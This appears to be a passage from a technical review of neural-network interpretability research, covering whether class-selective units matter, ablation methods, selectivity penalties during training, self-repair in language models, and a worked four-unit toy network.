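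The study has limits. Hayne and colleagues tested AlexNet on 50 classes but the other networks on only eight. Their measure of damage also scores a fall from 1st to 2nd place as smaller than a fall from 500th to 510th, even though only the first changes the network's answer.

### Comparing units within a layer

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, offered another explanation for the original result. Units in later layers tend to be more selective, but removing them often does less damage. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. Two units in a later layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Removing the more selective unit does more damage within each layer, but selectivity and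 damage appear to be negatively related across all four units, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

Amjad and colleagues trained dozens of fully connected networks on each of three image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. They removed units cumulatively, starting from either the most or the least selective. They confirmed that selectivity was a poor guide to the damage when they ranked all of a network's units together, but when they ranked units within each layer, removing the most selective ReLU units generally did more damage than removing units at random.

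This explanation doesn't fully settle the disagreement, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer of their CIFAR-10 network and found no relationship in the later ones. The difference may be due to batch normalisation, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks that used it. Removing units cumulatively may also contribute to the difference, since it can reveal units that compensate for each other's loss.

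Amjad and colleagues also describe a study by Ukita that tested selectivity for edge orientation rather than for a class. In the early layers, removing orientation-selective filters harmed classification more than removing unselective ones. In deeper layers, removing filters had little overall effect. So although class selectivity is a poor predictor of the damage from removing a unit, selectivity for a feature such as edge orientation may still predict it.

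### The sentiment neuron and the effect of retraining

OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* describes a well-known selective unit in a language model, a recurrent network with 4,096 units trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The unit strongly predicted whether a review was positive or negative.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained a logistic-regression classifier to recognise sentiment from the network's final hidden state. They then trained new classifiers on the hidden state without the sentiment neuron, and others on the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives their accuracy on four collections of reviews.

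| Reviews | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

The sentiment neuron alone did nearly as well as all 4,096 units, yet leaving it out lowered performance by at most 0.7 points. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 neurons, and most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron alone. The rest of the hidden state must therefore also contain plenty of information about sentiment.

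However, each classifier could learn to work without the neuron during training. This is a less demanding test than removing a unit from a finished network, whose later layers have fixed weights. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, show how large the difference can be. They trained a classifier to label English parts of speech from the activations of a translation network, and it reached 93.5% accuracy. When they kept only the 10% of neurons that it had relied on least, accuracy fell to 15.8%. A new classifier trained on those same neurons reached 80.6%. The sentiment neuron might therefore have been important to the original classifier even though a new one worked without it. Donnelly and Roegiest also did not test whether the language model needed the neuron to predict text.

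Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons from a translation network. Removing those most useful for identifying parts of speech or word meanings damaged its translations more than removing a comparison group did. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite this as evidence that removing linguistically selective units does more damage than removing less selective ones. However, the neurons in the comparison group had already come last in a separate ranking of importance to the network, which made this result likely.

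That separate ranking was based on how closely each neuron matched a neuron in other networks trained for the same task. Removing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. Removing neurons from the top of this ranking also did more damage than removing the linguistically selective ones.

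### Tests in newer models

In language models, removing a small set of neurons can impair one kind of task much more than others. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on six models and 46 tasks. Removing the 0.1% of neurons most strongly attributed to one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but lowered accuracy in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models then made grammatical errors, while their reasoning stayed largely intact. Removing neurons attributed to physical reasoning had the opposite effect.

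How researchers choose the neurons matters here. A common method of attribution multiplies a neuron's activation a by the gradient of the loss L with respect to it. The reasoning comes from a linear approximation:

L(0) ≈ L(a) − a · ∂L/∂a

Multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation estimates how the loss would change if the neuron were set to zero. Ablating neurons with high scores should therefore affect the loss, whether or not their activity is selective. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) similarly combines activation and gradient to find critical neurons in models that handle both images and text.

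*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares this kind of attribution with selective activity in 17 language models, using gradient times activation to find neurons specific to English or Chinese. In all 17, removing one language's neurons hurt that language more than the other when the results for both languages were combined. The effect held clearly for each language separately in only five models, although the test used just 44 sentences per language. Ranking neurons by how strongly they fire for a language gave different results, since a neuron can be very active for a language without the model depending on it.

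The choice of measure also changes the answer. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), the task was to identify who did what, when and where in a sentence. In larger models, removing neurons selective for "time" lowered the score for that role by 4.9% but raised the overall score by 1.0%. Removing neurons selective for "agent", the one who performs an action, hurt the two smallest models and helped the larger ones, one of them by 14.4%. The models received further training after the removal, so these figures have the same weakness as those for the sentiment neuron.

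Large groups of selective neurons can also be less critical than expected from their labels. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers removed 3,000 neurons specific to a concept from a 7-billion-parameter model. The model kept much of its knowledge of the concept, but its accuracy fell further as they removed more of the concept's neurons.

In models that combine vision and language, removing the neurons specific to a task does not always harm that task most. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) reports that removing neurons specific to reading text in images lowered performance on that task by 6.5 points and slightly improved performance on the three other tasks. Removing neurons shared between reading text and answering questions about images lowered text-reading performance by 9.8 points. The two groups may differ in size, so the comparison doesn't show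 that a shared neuron matters more than a specialised one.

The 2018 experiments by Morcos and Zhou remain the usual reference for ordinary image classifiers. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) lists them among its three closest predecessors, but it tests whether large weights are important, not whether selective units are.

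## Does a network need selective units in order to learn its task?

Image classifiers can learn to classify well with very little class selectivity in their units, although penalising selectivity heavily from the first epoch impairs learning. Ablation could not have shown either result, because it removes units from a network that has already been trained with them.

To find out whether a network needs selective units in order to learn its task, researchers have to intervene in its training, because removing units after training is not enough. Even if removing a bus-selective unit ruins a network's recognition of buses, the network might have recognised them just as well if researchers had discouraged such units during training, by spreading the same information over fifty units. A unit that does nothing useful in the finished network may also have helped the network to learn.

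### Training for and against selectivity

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos added a term to the loss of image classifiers, so that training would encourage or discourage selective units:

loss = −Σ y_c log(ŷ_c) − αμ

The first part is the usual classification error, summed over the classes, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. In the second part, μ is the network's mean selectivity, which is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. It leaves out the output layer, which has to be selective. Training lowers the loss, so a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up. With α = −1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss.

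They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and trained ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They repeated the training 20 times for each setting. The table shows how far they could lower selectivity and how accuracy on new images changed.

| Network | Mean selectivity with α = 0 | Lowered to | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
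| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

ResNet18 did best at α = −1, with an accuracy of 53.6%, up from 51.6%. This gain is hard to interpret because many kinds of constraint on training improve accuracy on new images. The small losses in the other networks are better evidence that most of their selectivity was unnecessary.

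Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18 and VGG16, the smallest setting tested, α = 0.1, lowered it significantly, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy was about 25%. ResNet20 also developed many dead units, which output zero for every image, but reviving them with a different activation function did not restore its accuracy.

A network might satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for its most class-selective mixtures. The stronger the penalty, the less selective these mixtures were, so the selectivity had not simply moved into mixtures. But the mixtures were still more selective than the single units, and in the last two convolutional layers the penalty hardly affected them. The experiment shows that single units can be much less selective, but a classifier still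 has to separate the classes somewhere before its output.

The results also depend on how performance is measured. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) summarises a follow-up study in which networks trained against selectivity coped better with natural changes to the images. Networks trained for selectivity could be more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake.

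Selectivity for features may harm performance less than selectivity for classes. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes small networks whose starting values were chosen so that more neurons would each respond to a single feature. This usually did not significantly harm performance, although some of the larger networks did slightly worse.

### Selective units early in training

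In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks learn class-selective units if they hardly need them. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured selectivity after each one. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's successive modules (groups of layers) within about the first fifth of the first epoch. In the first three, it then fell over a few epochs and settled at a lower level, while in the last it stayed high.

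The researchers also removed channels from copies of the network saved at different epochs, starting with the most selective. In the first and third modules, and less clearly in the second, this did more damage early in training than late, relative to the network's accuracy at the time. Removing channels in random order did about the same damage throughout training, but in these three modules it always did more damage than removing the most selective first. The selective units therefore mattered more early in training than late, but there is no sign that they ever mattered more than the average unit.

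Ranadive and colleagues found stronger evidence by suppressing selectivity in a network's first three modules, using Leavitt and Morcos's method with α = −20. The network learned significantly less well when they did this from the start of training, but did almost as well as an unpenalised network when they began after one to five epochs. With a weaker penalty of α = −1, the timing made little difference.

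They conclude that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from the first epochs. They suggest that a network is nearly linear when training begins, so all its layers can learn the same crude shortcuts for telling classes apart, and the later layers can rely on those in the earlier ones. In support, they found that early and late layers represented images similarly during the first epochs and much less similarly afterwards. They present this explanation as speculation, and other explanations might also fit the finding.

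The network also seems able to do without selectivity in the first epochs if it can become selective later. When the researchers removed the penalty after four epochs, the network had caught up by epoch 20. When they kept it on, the network had not recovered after 60 epochs. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) describes critical learning periods, early epochs that determine whether training succeeds. Ranadive and colleagues call the first epochs critical in this sense, but suppressing selectivity only in those epochs delayed learning without preventing it.

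The penalty was also very large. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, while guessing evenly among 1,000 classes gives a classification loss of ln 1000, or about 6.9. A penalty this large might disrupt an untrained network whatever property it targeted. Penalising an unrelated property just as strongly from the first epoch would test this.

### The opposite order in Capture the Flag

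Jaderberg and colleagues saw the reverse order in their agent. Information about the teammate's flag was spread over many neurons at 45,000 games and concentrated in one by about 200,000. The two findings may not conflict, because Ranadive and colleagues followed the mean selectivity of all the units in a module, while Jaderberg and colleagues looked for the best single neuron. In a layer of 1,000 units, the mean could fall from 0.4 to 0.2 while one unit's selectivity rose from 0.5 to 0.95.

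The tasks also differ. From the first batch, training labels push a classifier to separate the classes, but no label told the agent who held the flag. Its teammates also probably carried the flag less often in the early games, when all the agents played badly.

The units also come from different parts of different architectures. In ResNet-50, selectivity receded in the early and middle layers but rose and stayed high in the last module. The agent's neurons are in a recurrent hidden state, which is closer to the output, so their position is more like that of units in ResNet-50's last module.

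The agent may have gone through a similar early phase. The rise and fall of selectivity in ResNet-50 took about five of the 90 epochs, or 6% of training. The agent's first 45,000 games were 10% of its training, so selective neurons could have appeared and disappeared before the earliest stage that the preprint describes.

The point in training at which selective units appear does not show that a network uses them. Units that appear early could be a by-product of the network starting out nearly linear, and a unit that appears late could duplicate information that other neurons already carry. For ResNet-50, the best evidence of use came from suppressing selectivity and measuring accuracy.

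### Has anyone trained agents for or against selective units?

No published study appears to have trained a reinforcement-learning agent with a loss term that rewards or penalizes selectivity in its hidden units. *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a related method that encourages each hidden unit to be at or near zero most of the time. Such a unit need not be selective, since the few moments when it is active may have nothing in common.

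Other researchers have trained agents so that particular units represent facts chosen by a person. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues trained simulated robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. A term in the loss trained one layer to predict facts such as whether an opponent was within tagging range. In one version, the agents chose actions using only these predictions. Their team won 83% of two-against-two games, compared with 19% for ordinary agents, averaged over two training runs. Setting the range unit to "in range" made the agents much more likely to attempt a tag.

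This is the nearest thing to evidence that selective units help an agent to learn, but it has two weaknesses. First, the agents received the correct facts during training, which gave them more to learn from than rewards alone. Second, most of the benefit came from units for the direction and distance of opponents, which vary continuously. Agents trained to predict only those two facts won 80% of their games, compared with 23% for agents trained to predict only the other three (range, the attackers' strategy and which opponent to chase). Those three are more like "my teammate holds the flag". Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022) report in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* that their agents of this general type performed as well as ordinary ones, which suggests that such units need not harm performance but don't always improve it.

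A policy can also be trained on a highly selective code alone. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, sorted a trained agent's activations in 7 × 7 Go into 64 clusters, then trained a policy that received only the number of the current cluster, which is equivalent to 64 inputs with exactly one active at a time. This policy won 99.1% of its games, compared with 98.5% for the original agent. However, the opponent was a poor test, because a policy that always chose the same action won 97%. In the Atari game Breakout, the same method produced agents that did no better than random play.

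### Claims that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos argue in their position paper that researchers should make claims about the inside of a network that an experiment could prove wrong. They illustrate this by refining one claim in steps. The first version, that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how a network functions, is too vague to test. A more specific version is that if selectivity matters, a network should contain selective neurons. This version can be tested, but finding such neurons is weak evidence that selectivity matters unless researchers know how many would occur by chance and whether they could exist without being important.

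The next version predicts that removing selective neurons will lower accuracy. The strongest version also predicts which images will be affected and by how much. For example, removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. Its rival hypothesis is that the network relies more on mixtures of neurons, in which case removing a curve-selective mixture should do more damage than removing single neurons.

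Leavitt and Morcos write that this version separates necessity from sufficiency, but both of its experiments are ablations, which by their own argument cannot show that selectivity is sufficient. The predicted proportion is also doubtful, because the damage from ablating a neuron depends on the size of its activation and its outgoing weights as well as its selectivity.

Their standard is still useful for the Capture the Flag neurons. The claim that a neuron is "active if and only if the teammate holds the flag" could be proved wrong, but it predicts only the neuron's activity. The claim that compressed representations "enabled" complex behaviour is about what the agent does, but Jaderberg and colleagues don't say what result would count against it. A stronger claim would be that removing the teammate neuron changes the agent's choices more while the teammate has the flag than at other times,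 and more than removing a comparable neuron does.

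## Why can a selective unit be removed without effect?

Removing a selective unit may change nothing because other units carry the same information, or because no later part of the network uses the unit's activity. The outcome also depends on the value the experimenter substitutes for the unit's activation. A network with four hidden units can show all three effects and is small enough to check by hand.

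### A network with four units

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to follow its teammate. The state s is 1 if the teammate holds the flag and 0 if not, and the two states are equally common. Units u1 and u2 are each 1 when s = 1 and 0.2 when s = 0. Unit r always equals s, but its output weight is 0. Unit b is always 1. The agent follows its teammate if this score is above 0:

score = u1 + u2 + 0·r − 0.5b

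The table gives the score in both states after each intervention.

| Intervention | Score when s = 0 | Score when s = 1 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | 1.5 | Follows only when s = 1 |
| Set u1 to zero | −0.3 | 0.5 | Follows only when s = 1 |
| Set u1 and u2 to zero | −0.5 | −0.5 | Never follows |
| Set r to zero | −0.1 | 1.5 | Follows only when s = 1 |
| Set b to zero | 0.4 | 2.0 | Always follows |
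| Set b to its mean, 1 | −0.1 | 1.5 | Follows only when s = 1 |
| Set u1 to its mean, 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | Always follows |
| Set u1 and u2 to their means | 0.7 | 0.7 | Always follows |

The class selectivity index is 1 for r, (1 − 0.2) / (1 + 0.2) = 0.67 for u1 and u2, and 0 for b. An experimenter who ranked the units by selectivity would expect r to matter most and b least. But zero-ablating r has no effect, while zero-ablating b makes the agent wrong half the time.

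### Redundant units

Units u1 and u2 are redundant because either one alone can raise the score above 0 when the teammate has the flag. Zeroing u1 lowers that score from 1.5 to 0.5, so the agent still follows its teammate. An experimenter who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both stops the agent from ever following its teammate.

The redundancy is complete only for the final decision. If the agent instead followed with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)), zeroing u1 would lower that probability from 82% to 62% when s = 1.

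Whether a unit is redundant also depends on the rest of the network. Suppose b's output weight were −1.3 instead of −0.5. The intact agent would make the same decisions, with scores of −0.9 and 0.7. But zeroing u1 would lower the score at s = 1 to −0.3, and the agent would stop following, even though u1's activity is the same in both versions.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes redundancy on a much larger scale. A probe used 9,216 neurons of the language model BERT to recognise text written by AI. For each AI generator, the researchers selected between 53 and 92 informative neurons and replaced their activations with averages. For GPT-4's text, this lowered the probe's accuracy of 98.8% by 0.03 percentage points, while replacing random neurons lowered it by 0.01 points. The effect was also negligible for four of the other five generators, and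 for the last, accuracy fell by about one point.

u1 looks important under a different intervention, patching, which copies an activation from one situation into another. Copying u1's value of 1 from s = 1 into s = 0 raises the score from −0.1 to 0.7, so the agent wrongly follows. Patching u2 has the same effect.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and zeroing can disagree in this way whenever the units' contributions to the score add up. Patching a unit shifts the score by the difference between the unit's values in the two situations, here 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Zeroing it shifts the score by the unit's current value, here 0.2. Neither shift limits the size of the other, so patching any one unit can change the decision even when zeroing any one unit does not.

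### Units that nothing reads

Unit r is unnecessary because its output weight is 0. Patching distinguishes it from u1, because no value written into r can change the score.

Trained networks can also hold information that no longer affects their output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports experiments in which vision transformers, a type of image-processing network, counted objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for image patches showing objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. The counts may be left over from earlier steps that did use them.

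When an ablation has no effect, the removed information may be unused or may have copies elsewhere, and the ablation alone can't show which. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a recurrent network that solves mazes and Sudoku puzzles. Probes could decode many facts about the task from its hidden states, yet removing the directions they used had weak effects, often comparable to removing random directions. Those directions could be unused, like r, or have copies elsewhere, like u1. Interventions on the whole state had much stronger effects, so the network must use something in it.

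### Constant units that set a threshold

Unit b has no information about the flag, but it sets the threshold that the combined activation of u1 and u2 must exceed for the agent to follow. Zeroing b removes that threshold, so the agent follows even at s = 0, when the activations of u1 and u2 are low.

Large language models contain activations that behave like b. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports up to four among the roughly 40,000 activations in a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B. The largest was about 10,000 times the median and varied little with the input. Setting the four to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect.

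Zeroing massive activations does not severely damage every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Zeroing the activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.07 to 6,249 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B. Replacing them with their means made almost no difference in either model.

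Constant units can also mislead researchers who are looking for neurons with specific knowledge. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Yavuz gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, two-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 neurons chosen for their effect reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The reduction carried over to reworded and new questions.

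Replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, so the zeroing results do not show that the neurons held facts about capitals. The activations had a median size of 2.53 and typically differed by only 0.12 from their average over other questions. Zeroing them therefore removed a nearly constant signal, which the comparison with random neurons could not reveal.

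### Why the replacement value matters

In the four-unit network, zeroing u1 is harmless, but replacing it with its mean causes an error. The mean, 0.6, is higher than u1's normal value when the teammate doesn't have the flag, so it raises the score from −0.1 to 0.3 and the agent follows when it shouldn't. Resampling u1 from a randomly chosen moment would cause the same error in the quarter of steps where s = 0 and the sampled value is 1.

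With the stronger threshold of 1.3, the result is reversed. Zeroing u1 stops the agent from ever following, while replacing u1 with its mean gives scores of −0.5 and 0.3, which leave both decisions correct. So neither method is less damaging in general, although mean ablation did more damage in the image classifier where Morcos and colleagues compared the two.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these interventions on one scale. Let a be a unit's normal value in the current situation, a′ its value in the opposite situation, and m the midpoint between them. Writing the value v then gives a dose of

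λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two situations, and −1 gives the unit its value from the opposite situation. For u1, mean ablation has a dose of 0 in both states. Zero ablation has a dose of −1.5 when s = 1, which overshoots the opposite value, and 1.5 when s = 0, which exaggerates the normal signal. Zeroing u1 therefore pushes it past its normal "no flag" value in both states.

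Experimenters rarely know the dose. Ahmad and colleagues calculated it for mean ablation of two components of the language model GPT-2 small. The average dose was close to 0 for both components, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of cases for one and 8% for the other.

The replacement value also affects how the agent fails. Zeroing both u1 and u2 makes it never follow, and replacing both with their means makes it always follow. Either way, the agent loses all the information about the flag that affected its decision. Someone who saw only one of these results might conclude that the units make the agent follow (from zeroing) or stop it from following (from mean replacement).

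### Compensation by later layers

In the four-unit network, u2's activation stays the same when an experimenter removes u1. In a deeper network, removing a unit can change the activity of later ones. Add a unit d in a later layer, with an output weight of 1:

d = max(0, r − 2u1)

In the intact network, d is always 0, because r − 2u1 is −0.4 when s = 0 and −1 when s = 1. Zeroing u1 raises d to 1 when s = 1, and the score stays at 1.5. Even zeroing both u1 and u2 no longer changes a decision, since d raises the score at s = 1 to 0.5. The agent now depends on r, which would have appeared useless in any test that removed one unit at a time.

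Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and a well-known case occurs in GPT-2 small. Given text such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, help produce the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing these three heads changes the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from an original value of 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

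Gong and colleagues searched for backups by measuring how much the effect of removing a head grew once the three main heads were gone. This measure separated the eight backups from the other heads with an area under the ROC curve of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for the effect of removing each head from the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the area fell to about 0.40, so general damage to the model does not explain the result.

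Tests on the intact network can provably fail to distinguish a backup unit like d from a unit that never becomes active under any conditions. In the intact network, both always have an activation of 0, and removing either one alone has no effect. The two can be told apart only after u1 is removed.

### Is self-repair real?

Ahmad and colleagues accept that later components respond to an ablation but dispute that anything switches on. They argue that many of these components were already opposing the signal before it was removed. Suppose a later unit c always equals 0.4u1 and has an output weight of −1. When u1 is 1, it adds 1 to the score directly and subtracts 0.4 through c. Zeroing u1 removes both contributions, so the score falls by 0.6 instead of 1. This looks like compensation, but c still equals 0.4u1.

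To test this, the researchers asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons step by step from their normal values to the values for the opposite kind of statement. A component like c would respond in proportion from the start, while one that switches on, like d, would respond only once the signal had fallen far enough.

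When the main neurons' signal weakened, 68 of 81 later components responded reliably, and their responses were close to linear. Ahmad and colleagues call 52 of these components counterweights because they supported the correct answer more, or opposed it less, as the signal weakened. The other 16 reinforced the main neurons. Lines fitted to the responses at three levels of weakening predicted the responses at two levels in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

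When the outputs of two of the heads that produce the correct name in GPT-2 small were changed, seven of the ten later heads measured from the published circuit responded roughly in proportion, all in the opposite direction. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head known to suppress whatever the model is about to predict. Five of the seven were backup heads, and their slopes were much smaller, from −0.02 to −0.13. Some of the apparent repair in this model is therefore probably a loss of suppression.

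This is good evidence for standing opposition, but it doesn't rule out backups that switch on. The fitted lines describe averages over hundreds of prompts, which could be smooth even if a component switched on at a different dose for each prompt. The linear behaviour also held only for doses between −1 and 1, and zeroing a component can go beyond that range. In the toy example, d starts to respond when u1 falls below 0.5, so replacing u1 with its mean of 0.6 would not activate d.

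The results of Gong and colleagues fit either explanation. They compared each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and two measurements cannot distinguish a linear change from a sudden switch. The extra damage from joint removal doesn't show which explanation is right either. Zeroing u1 alone lowers the score by 0.6 and zeroing c alone raises it by 0.4. These effects add up to a fall of 0.2, but zeroing both lowers the score by 0.6. Under both explanations, removing components one at a time can underestimate their importance.

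### Activations the network never met in training

An ablation can create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. Without ablation, u1 in the toy is never 0 while r is 1, and this combination activates d. The agent makes the same decisions without u1 and u2 only because of a pathway that does not contribute to its normal behaviour.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can push activations outside their natural range. Suppose two units' natural activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around their average, (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first unit's value from one with the second unit's value from the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They tested three common methods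 of intervention on language models, and all three produced activations outside the natural range.

Such activations aren't always a problem. Setting r to 1,000 in the original four-unit network would be highly unnatural but harmless, because nothing uses r. Grant and colleagues warn about interventions that activate hidden pathways, because these can produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason or cause changes that a particular test misses. So if an ablation leaves an agent's play unchanged, the agent can manage without the unit but may still normally use it.

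### Information spread over many units

The toy network has a separate unit for each role, but trained networks often mix several kinds of information in the same units. Suppose p is whether a teammate has the flag, q is whether an opponent is near, and two units carry p + q and p − q. A later layer can recover p by adding the units and q by subtracting the second from the first. Removing either unit disrupts the recovery of both p and q. To remove only p, an experimenter has to remove the direction in which both units rise together, which leaves q in the first unit and −q in the second.

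In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such mixtures in recurrent networks with 256 units, trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They focused on two tasks that have little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the activation function tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, and others used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

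They wanted to lower accuracy on each task without lowering it on the other, which neuroscientists call a double dissociation. Their score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with negative results counted as 0. If the intended drops are 50 and 45 percentage points and the unintended drops are 10 and 8, the score is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35.

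| What the researchers removed | Tanh networks | Softplus networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units selective for each task | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Subspaces at right angles to each other | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Subspaces at any angle | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Removing selective units from the tanh networks scored 0.00 because the unintended damage was at least as large as the smaller intended effect, so the score doesn't show that the removal was harmless. A unit counted as selective here if its activity varied more during one task than during the other.

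A flexible enough search might find separate subspaces in any network, so Saha and colleagues checked whether their search could fail. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, the best score was only 0.05. In another set of networks, discussed below, the learned subspaces scored 0.26 on average. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the correct answers before the search, and comparable random subspaces scored 0.001.

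This further set consisted of ten tanh networks that received noisy information about motion and colour, and a signal indicating which to report. For each of these variables, Saha and colleagues found the single direction in activation space that best predicted it. Removing any one direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, even though the direction for the signal predicted the signal almost perfectly. But removing a 15-dimensional subspace for motion reduced accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%.

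This task requires a signal indicating which fact to report, so other directions in the networks must have carried that signal too. The networks also received it again at every step, so they could replace some of what the experimenters had removed. The FTW agent's situation is similar, because its screen shows the status of the flags in every frame.

Jiang (2026) explains in *Refit the Probe* why removing one direction reveals little about whether a network needs the information. If two units carry the same fact and a probe reads only one, removing that unit makes the probe fail but leaves the fact available in the other. In small networks trained to keep track of a changing state, Jiang removed the direction a probe had used and then trained a new probe. In one network, the original probe was 98.7% accurate and the new one was 98.8% accurate.

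Jiang then kept removing directions until no new linear probe could do better than chance. Two pretrained language models adapted to these tasks lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy as a result, but lost less than 3% when random subspaces of the same size were removed. The probe-based method may still leave information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

Removing a single unit can also understate how much a model relies on the feature that unit responds to. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), one unit in a language model distinguished grammatical words such as "the" from words with more content. Removing its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. But removing the direction for the same distinction from the whole layer's output increased the model's error 148 times as much as removing a random direction did.

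### Is there one set of necessary neurons?

A behaviour might depend on a unique group of neurons even if it doesn't depend on any single one. Yavuz tested this by trying all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons. The model was answering two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but a model that stops after the first step would answer Simba.

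Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the run on the two-step question. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three small language models. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did. Copying all 12 of the original neurons was rarely necessary, and the smallest subsets that changed the answer had one to eight neurons.

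In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference for the correct answer was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. The toy works in the same way. With a threshold of 0.5, the score at s = 0 is only 0.1 below the point at which the agent follows, so patching either u1 or u2 is enough. With a threshold of 1.3, the score is 0.9 below that point, and the agent follows only after both patches.

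The pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the results. The search also covered only 12 neurons, chosen mainly for their individual effects, so it could have missed other sets. Copying activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer substantially, which suggests that some of the effect was general disruption. These subsets are sufficient to change an answer but not necessary for producing it.

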